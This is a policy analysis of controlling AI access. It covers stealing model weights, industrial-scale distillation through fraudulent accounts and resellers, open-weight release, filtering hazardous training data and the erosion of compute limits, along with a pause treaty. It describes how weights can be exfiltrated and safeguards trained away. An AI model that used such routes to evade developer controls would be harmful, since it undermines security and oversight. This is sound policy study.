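The shutdown probably denied little to determined attackers. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview on a multi-step simulated cyberattack. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Chinese companies also released two strong open-weight models around the time of the order. This doesn't show that the alternatives matched Mythos 5, but attackers still had capable models to use.

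### Keeping weights from thieves

Customer screening does not stop someone from stealing the model's weights. A thief gets the whole model, can remove its safeguards by training it further, and can run it where the developer can't monitor it. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the network. It sets out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable governments.

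The basic ways to protect a model's weights are to keep fewer copies, give fewer people access to them and encrypt them even while chips are using them. These measures slow research, because the developer's own staff need to modify and test the model every day. A company weighs that delay against its own losses from a theft. It would not bear most of the damage if a thief used the model to attack hospitals or power grids, so it will probably spend less on security than the public would want. This is a good reason for governments to set minimum security standards.

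Developers can also limit how fast the servers that hold the weights can send data out, which gives security staff more time to notice a theft. This works because the weights are large. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second.

A limit on outgoing data must still leave room for the text that customers request. At about four bytes per token, a terabyte holds 250 billion tokens. A model with a few dozen approved users would take a very long time to send out that much text, but a popular one could do it in days, so a patient thief could hide the weights in its ordinary traffic.

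Export law applies more easily to model weights than to remote use of a model, because the weights are the technology itself. The AI Diffusion framework added the weights of closed models to the control list, but the United States has repealed that framework. A licence requirement would in any case restrain law-abiding companies more than it would restrain a foreign intelligence service.

### Copying a model through its answers

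A developer can distill a strong model without breaking into any system, by asking it many questions, keeping the best answers and training its own model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

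Companies do this on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The Chinese company MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek's use was so small that it would probably have a negligible effect on the company's next model, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

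In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide who the customer is and where the requests come from. Some operators spread requests over pools of accounts. MiniMax reportedly switched its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release.

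The agencies also described prompts that make a model write out its reasoning step by step. Developers often hide this reasoning because a rival's model trained on it can learn how to solve a problem as well as what the answer is.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns were conducted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. American officials had raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July, where Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment, AsiaOne reports.

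Distillation is a standard technique. Developers everywhere use it to turn their own large models into cheaper ones, and the agencies accept that it has legitimate uses. The American complaint is about fake accounts and breaches of terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. But a breach of contract is not necessarily a crime, and enforcing a contract against a company in China is hard.

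### Limits on bulk querying

A provider can cap each customer's requests, look for accounts with similar payment details, and investigate new accounts that immediately send requests at full volume. These measures make distillation harder but are unlikely to stop it altogether, because a useful dataset can be fairly small.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that someone could distil DeepSeek's R1 with around 4 billion tokens. Across 24,000 accounts, that is about 170,000 tokens each, which an ordinary programmer could easily use in a week, so a provider would have to notice that the accounts were working together. If the accounts were spread over several providers and resellers, no single company could see the whole pattern. The agencies therefore want companies to share information, but competitors have no established system for doing so.

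The agencies' most controversial suggestion is that providers quietly give worse answers to customers they suspect of distillation. A distiller that was told could switch accounts. But The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing that its answers were worse. Researchers who test models for safety also send large numbers of unusual questions. The agencies say providers should inform these researchers of any changes, but a provider would first have to distinguish them from distillers.

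A surer method is not to sell the strongest model widely, but this costs the developer revenue and keeps the public from using the model.

### How much distillation narrows the gap

One American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The published evidence better supports the second view.

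Epoch AI examined DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into several smaller Qwen models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 33.8%, compared with R1's 71.5%. A model with 32 billion parameters came much closer to R1, scoring 94.3% in mathematics and 62.1% in science. Narrow skills seem easier to distill into a small model than broad knowledge.

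Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by several times. It thinks this would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but probably not close it. The estimate combines two slightly different kinds of savings, in training data and in model size, and Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy.

Distilled answers also can't replace the most expensive part of training. Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use these answers to give a model a good start. The largest gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, and a developer needs its own chips and practice tasks for that.

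Release dates cast doubt on some of the strongest American claims. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. But V3 came out in December 2024, and most of the models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out months later, so they could have helped only with later versions of DeepSeek's models.

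The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for about 18 days in total before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last stages of training but are unlikely to explain most of K3's ability. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, so distillation may have contributed considerably more in total.

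Blocking distillation would therefore probably slow Chinese developers but not stop them. It might matter more for particular uses, such as military systems. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have trained systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But a small specialised model needs less data, so a limit on bulk querying is least likely to prevent this kind of training.

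### Releasing weights to everyone

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and open weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. A developer that withdraws an open-weight model can't delete copies people have already downloaded, see how they use them or stop anyone from training the safeguards away.

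K3's release intensified a dispute among the heads of American technology companies, summarised in Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in July 2026 that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter he organised in support of open weights. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saw wide access as protection against a handful of companies and governments controlling the technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, though not a blanket ban on open weights.

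Companies have commercial interests in this debate, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The arguments for open models still deserve an answer. Outside researchers can study an open model in ways that a paid service does not allow, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. The June shutdown also strengthened the argument about power, because nobody could have switched off a model that customers were running themselves.

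The case against open release is that it permanently gives attackers the same tools as defenders. In cybersecurity, which side benefits more depends on how quickly defenders can find and fix flaws. The balance looks worse for defenders in biology, because a new vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software patch. A government could sensibly allow open release of a model with strong programming skills but forbid it for one that gave real help with biological weapons.

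A rule on publishing model weights would have to apply before release. Regulators could require a developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, since someone will remove them after release. A developer could also offer a model as a paid service for several months and publish the weights only if no serious misuse appeared. This would reveal some dangers, but attackers might wait for the weights before trying anything a provider could notice.

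American rules would do little about models released in China. American export controls also generally exempt published information, and Reddie notes that they have not so far covered open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If that continues, a company that releases a new hacking capability only to trusted defenders would give them roughly four months to repair their software before attackers get something similar.

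The size of the best open models limits who can run them privately. Compressed to four bits per parameter, K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes. That is more than the memory of sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Most people would need to rent a server, and the rental company could check their identity. Smaller models with similar abilities would remove this obstacle.

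### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. This is particularly appealing for open-weight models because users can't simply switch the protection off.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026 (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer could not remove without ruining the product.

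Filtering should work better where a task depends on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge.

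The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, filtered viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. James Black, Moritz Hanke and colleagues then trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025). The model became better at predicting the sequences of viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to identify coronavirus mutations that evade immunity, although its score of 0.6 was not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Anyone with the sequences, which are publicly available, could partly undo the filter.

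There is a case for controlling the most sensitive biological data at its source. A database could require researchers to prove their identity and describe their project, and let them analyse the data on its own computers without downloading it. These controls would best suit new measurements of how particular mutations make a virus more transmissible or more deadly. Few laboratories can produce such data, and those that do could agree on access rules before publishing. Restricting sequences that have been online for years would mostly inconvenience honest researchers. Controls on new data would still hinder vaccine developers, who need much of the same information.

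Governments could also try to deny rival developers ordinary training data, such as solutions written by experts or simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Beren doubts that this would hold Chinese companies back for long. China has plenty of experts who could write the same material, and Beren suspects that its companies prefer distillation mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnect argues that Chinese laboratories inside large technology groups need distillation less because they can use data from the group's other businesses. The agencies' accusations against Alibaba suggest that such companies still find distillation useful. If a government blocked both distillation and foreign data suppliers, Chinese developers would face higher costs and some delay, but they could replace most of what they lost.

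## Keeping the controls effective as technology improves

Critics of non-proliferation expect every control on access to AI to delay other developers without stopping them. Their argument has four premises: a given capability needs less compute each year, compute gets cheaper, developers can train on scattered or ordinary hardware, and excluded countries learn to make their own chips. If these premises are right, a fixed limit will eventually fail to keep a capability scarce, however well officials enforce it.

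### Less compute for the same capability

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, including better training data and network designs, that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, nearly all the evidence suggests that the required compute falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. However, the data are limited, and relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

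Image recognition allows a more exact measurement, because researchers can train models to the same accuracy every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell 200-fold in four years, or nearly fourfold a year. Most of the fall came from better algorithms, which halved the necessary compute every nine months, while the price of computing on AI chips halved about every two years.

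These rates may not apply to small training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little at small scale and much more at large scale. In an invented example from the paper, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone trying to reproduce a large model under a low compute limit would get only the smaller gains.

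In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. In their experiment, better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

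Falling hardware prices are a slower and steadier trend, and they mainly help people who can buy chips legally. Paying a smuggler double the normal price cancels out about two years of falling prices, so export controls can cause a one-time delay in this effect.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and governments ban training runs above 10^24. The compute required has to fall a hundredfold before anyone can reach that capability within the limit. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, this takes log(100) ÷ log(*g*) years. The limit stays effective for about 4.2 years if *g* is three, and two years if *g* is ten. At the 1.9-fold annual rate from Patel and Han's small models, it stays effective for about seven years.

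Cheaper hardware doesn't change these dates, because a limit in FLOP doesn't depend on price. But cheaper hardware lets more people afford the training run. The table assumes that the first run costs $100 million and that the price of compute halves every two years.

| Years after the first run | Compute needed, falling threefold a year | Cost | Compute needed, falling tenfold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
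| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $24 million | 10^25 | $7 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.6 million | 10^24 | $500,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.3 million | 10^23 | $35,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $310,000 | 10^22 | $2,500 |

With the two trends combined, the cost falls a hundredfold in 3.2 years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and 1.7 years at the faster one. A spending threshold therefore becomes outdated sooner than a FLOP threshold.

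A training run below the legal limit can still need more chips than most people can get. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, can perform about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in six months at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation. A cluster of that size could produce the capability after about six years at the slower rate, or just under three at the faster one. Their draft would still make the run illegal without approval, but inspectors would have no routine way of noticing it.

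These calculations assume that people trying to get around the limit learn about better methods as soon as anyone finds them. Leading companies now keep many methods secret, which would make the limit last longer. The rates also can't continue forever, since any capability must require some minimum amount of compute. Nobody knows what that minimum is, so a government can't count on progress reaching it before the capability becomes cheap.

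### Training on scattered or ordinary hardware

In ordinary training, chips exchange their corrections to the model after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. Suppose two sites with sixteen H100s each are training a 50-billion-parameter model together. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections is 100 gigabytes and takes about 13 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. If a step takes 10 seconds to compute, the chips would be idle almost 99% of the time.

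Newer methods let each site take many steps alone before the sites combine their results. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, sites typically combine results every 500 steps. In the example above, the chips would compute for 83 minutes and then wait 13, so they would be busy 86% of the time. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens across sites on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

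A hundred sites with sixteen H100s each could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, or a month if slow links between the sites halved their efficiency. That is far less than frontier models use, but it is above the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

However, distributed training doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Those hundred sites would hold 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million at the price used earlier, and somebody would have to buy them without attracting attention. Location checks and sales records could reveal the purchases even if no single site looked suspicious. The model also has to fit in each site's memory, unless the developer splits it across sites and accepts much more communication between them. Distributed training therefore weakens limits on cluster size far more than it weakens controls on chip sales.

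Consumer hardware weakens controls on running models more than controls on training them. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments could hardly license every gaming computer. But some of the largest open-weight models would not fit on sixteen H100 chips, so the models a laptop can run today are well short of the best.

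### China's own chips

Export controls depend on the excluded country being unable to replace what it can't buy. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, but Epoch AI's forecasts imply that its gap with Nvidia in high-bandwidth memory will shrink about 2.6-fold a year until 2028. If the gap kept shrinking at that rate, Huawei would catch up in about 2030, though growing quickly from a tiny base is much easier than matching the world's largest supplier.

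Memory is one of several obstacles. Chinese factories have to make advanced chips without ASML's EUV machines, so they use older equipment that needs more steps and produces more defective chips. This is the best reason to doubt that China will catch up soon. Nvidia's chips also keep improving, so Huawei's can get much better and still be well behind.

China doesn't have to catch up with Nvidia to reach a fixed level of capability, though. At 50% utilisation, which may be optimistic for Huawei's chips, the roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The chip controls therefore can no longer ensure that China lacks the compute for one very large training run.

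### A lead can outlast a limit

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that leading developers benefit from efficiency too. In their model, a developer's spending *i* buys *f_h(i)* operations, which algorithms turn into performance *p = f_a(f_h(i))*. Better chips improve *f_h*, and better algorithms improve *f_a*. Either improvement makes a fixed level of performance cost less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also means the same spending buys higher performance, which helps everyone who is already spending (the performance effect).

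They illustrate this with a large company, a smaller one and an individual, whose budgets all stay the same. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to train a model with some new capability, followed by the smaller company and eventually the individual. By then the large company has used the same efficiency gains to train a better model, so it keeps its advantage.

This may help to explain why the best Chinese models are less than a year behind even though the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. Suppose both countries triple their compute each year and share improvements that triple its efficiency over the same period. Together, these gains have the same effect as increasing each country's compute ninefold a year. At that rate, China would always reach each American capability just under 11 months later, even though the United States would keep its sevenfold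 advantage indefinitely.

Real leaders may do better than this because they can increase their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret. They do worse where performance has a ceiling. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The leader can't improve much on that, so others catch up.

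Whether a lasting lead is enough depends on a control's purpose. A government that wants a military or economic advantage over a rival cares mostly about the gap between them, and chip controls could maintain that gap for as long as the rival can't make enough chips of its own. Even a small lead can be valuable when two AI systems compete directly, as in trading or war.

A government that wants to keep terrorists from engineering a virus needs to keep a particular ability out of their reach, and the access effect defeats that aim. Toner calls this kind of aim a "fixed-capability target" and distinguishes it from a "frontier target". She considers export controls realistic for reducing how many players can build the largest computing clusters, but useless for stopping someone from stacking eight AI chips in a basement.

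The risk of losing control of an AI system is harder to classify. Keeping chips from everyone else does not restrain the leading developer, and even if that developer recognised the danger and stopped, more and more others would become able to build the same system. A limit meant to prevent this has to keep every developer below a fixed level of capability, and it becomes outdated as technology improves, just as a control on misuse does.

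The US government has rarely made clear which of these aims its policy serves. Toner said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that there has been very little agreement on the goal of export controls, partly because hurting China was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on. Without a clear goal, a government can't tell whether its controls are still working.

### The acceleration of 2026

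All these timings depend on how fast AI methods are improving, and evidence is growing that the pace has increased. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

OpenAI then published its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. METR, which tests AI models and studies their risks, analysed the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February, 7.1 times as fast.

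A model's loss can fall because its developer uses more compute or uses compute more efficiently, but only greater efficiency makes a compute limit outdated sooner. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a sudden fall in loss without a lasting change in the pace of improvement. The test data was also OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the company admits the sample was small.

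Two broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling.

METR's study of Anthropic is more useful here because it tried to separate the effect of better research from that of more compute. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute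 did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

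The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same boost as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. This explanation fits the public data well, and METR's team also thought that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. Its claim that AI is now the main cause depends heavily on the redacted evidence.

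If METR is right, compute limits could become outdated much faster. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on both compute and methods. If better methods alone have doubled the overall pace, they must be improving at more than twice their old rate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, suggests two to three times the old rate.

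Doubling the pace means two years' progress happens in one, so a threefold annual fall in required compute becomes ninefold. Tripling the pace makes it 27-fold. The 10^24 limit in the earlier example would then last between 1.4 and 2.1 years, instead of 4.2. That assumes Anthropic's methods reach everyone else immediately, which they won't, so the limit should last longer for outsiders.

Compute limits also miss some of the progress that comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) compared open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss and found that newer ones still improved at about half the rate of the best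 open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that holds for closed models, a limit on pretraining alone would at most halve the pace of progress. A limit on total training compute would slow progress more, provided it counted reinforcement learning in full.

Automated research could strengthen controls on compute in one way, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need AI chips to think. If AI agents do most of the work of finding better methods, a developer with few chips will have fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. This would help preserve the leaders' advantage, but it would do less to keep any particular capability scarce once the leaders' discoveries had leaked.

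### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of governments restricting a dangerous technology for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and is still in force. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that a similar treaty would not restrain AI. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested weapons after the treaty took effect in 1970, and Israel is widely believed to have them. India's first test used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan enriched uranium with centrifuge designs A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands,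 and Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. North Korea joined the treaty but later withdrew.

Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is far fewer than many people expected. If a control on AI slowed the spread of a dangerous capability that much, most of its supporters would call it a success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty wasn't the only reason, since many countries had American or Soviet protection and never wanted a bomb.

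Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. The paper argues that enforcement was possible at all because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

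That bottleneck has barely eased, because every new bomb still needs its own fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and the laws of physics rule out reducing that amount a thousandfold. Enrichment has become easier, though, since centrifuges need much less space and electricity than the plants of the 1940s, which helped Pakistan build its bomb.

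AI chips are physical too, but the number needed for a given capability keeps falling, and one successful training run can yield any number of copies of a model. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Algorithms are more like the knowledge of how to build a bomb, which spread fairly widely. Governments could tolerate that because the knowledge was little use without the material.

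The nuclear record therefore supports controlling the largest training runs, which still need a scarce and visible input. It gives much less support for trying to keep a fixed AI capability scarce for fifty years.

### Tightening the limits

Governments could lower their compute limits as methods improve. To offset a threefold annual gain in efficiency, they would have to cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 10^22 over 4.2 years. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. By then the rules would cover many universities, small companies and some owners of gaming computers. Inspections would become more intrusive and less reliable as the number of sites grew.

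Another option is to limit what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan (2026) describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would not train models below a given loss until they were better able to understand and monitor them. Companies could not get round such a limit with better pretraining methods, since these lower the loss directly. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so companies would have an incentive to put more effort into that. Companies' loss figures are also hard to compare because they use different test data and divide up text differently. Outsiders would depend on the developers' own measurements.

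Restricting research would address the cause of the problem. If governments could reduce the annual fall in required compute from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 10^24 limit in the example would last more than 11 years. But useful research often needs very little compute. METR (2026) describes a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contributions such as Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights more efficiently, were later used in frontier-scale models, including Kimi K2. By April 2026, AI agents had made four of the recent contributions.

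A chip limit strict enough to prevent small-scale AI research would also cover much ordinary science. Without such a limit, officials would have to control publications, conversations and code. This would severely restrict academic freedom and hinder research that makes AI cheaper or safer, since the same methods often serve several purposes. A treaty could ban particular kinds of research, but inspectors would find a secret experiment on eight chips much harder to detect than a large data centre.

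Governments could instead cap the production of AI chips. This is easier to enforce because few companies make the chips or the memory they use. A cap would slow both the growth in total supply and the fall in hardware prices. It would also raise costs for hospitals, scientists and businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and the countries that make chips would lose revenue. The chips already sold would be enough for at least 200 frontier training runs. Above all, China would have to accept the cap too, or it would have even more reason to expand its own industry.

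Each of these measures could make controls last longer, but none would keep a given level of AI capability scarce indefinitely unless governments almost stopped algorithmic progress. That would require far more surveillance than they have so far been willing to impose.

### Using the time to build defences

Toner instead wants governments to make society harder to attack during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. They could help power companies and hospitals repair their software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Access controls would still be useful because each month of delay gives defenders more time. She supports keeping the newest models private for a while and testing them to predict which dangers will spread next.

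*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread gets less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. Defences remain useful whether a dangerous model comes from a foreign company, a thief or an open release.

This approach would also require governments to spend heavily on defences against attacks that might never happen, and thousands of organisations would have to act. Toner wants several ambitious projects for each threat, but admits they may not be enough if AI advances very quickly or several dangers arrive together.

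The time available may also be much shorter than the compute calculations suggest. Open-weight models lag the frontier by an average of four months, while the required compute would take two to four years to fall a hundredfold. If governments want a buffer of several years, they also have to delay open releases and prevent the theft of weights.

Defences against misuse may not help against loss of control. People have long adapted to new tools used by criminals and hostile states, but they have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control, which she explicitly leaves out of her argument.

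## Designing a pause on development

Many of the people most worried about loss of control want to pause development until researchers know how to make more capable models safe. Governments would need many of the same tools for a pause as for access controls, but they would also need the consent of countries whose access to advanced AI they now try to limit.

### What a pause adds to access controls

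The chip records that officials need to enforce an export ban would also help them enforce a pause. A chip licence can restrict what the buyer trains, and a cap on cluster size can apply to companies such as Microsoft as well as to smugglers.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines a pause for signatories with non-proliferation controls on everyone else. Governments that signed would neither carry out nor permit work that made material progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Only those governments could own or operate chips that might help someone build it.

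The United States can restrict chip sales on its own, but China already has enough chips to train a large model. A pause therefore needs China's agreement, and American officials would have to let China inspect American companies' data centres to prove that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had paused too.

Small-scale research also matters more under a pause. A country that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate small experiments elsewhere, since it can use the resulting methods itself. Under a pause, every better method lets developers train more capable models within the permitted limits, and an experiment on eight chips can produce such a method.

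### Whether export controls make a pause easier

Supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls keep the number of parties to a pause small. The American and Chinese governments could together cover about 82% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between those two, with no enforcement elsewhere, would fail when the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years. Keeping chips scarce elsewhere would delay that. But the other 18% still came to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for 36 training runs on 100,000 chips each.

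The controls may also give China a reason to sign. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks China would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. China will have less reason to sign if Huawei catches up with Nvidia.

Critics reply that the controls destroy the trust a pause would need. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Many American supporters of the controls openly want to keep China behind, so Chinese officials could easily see a proposed pause as another way to do that.

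Distrust has not prevented arms control in the past. From 1949 the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The two superpowers still agreed to limit their missile forces in 1972 and to scrap a whole class of missiles in 1987. But those forces were roughly equal, whereas a pause now would keep China behind the United States.

Export controls have damaged the records a pause would rely on. The owners of China's many smuggled chips have good reason to keep them off any register. Chinese companies are also buying more Huawei chips, which don't appear in American companies' sales records. Inspectors would find it easier to count the same number of chips if Nvidia had sold them openly.

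On balance, controls on countries outside a deal would help a pause. Controls on China would help only if the United States were willing to trade them away, for example by lifting them once Chinese chips were under inspection. If it kept them regardless, it would be asking China to accept a permanent disadvantage.

### What would stop and what would continue

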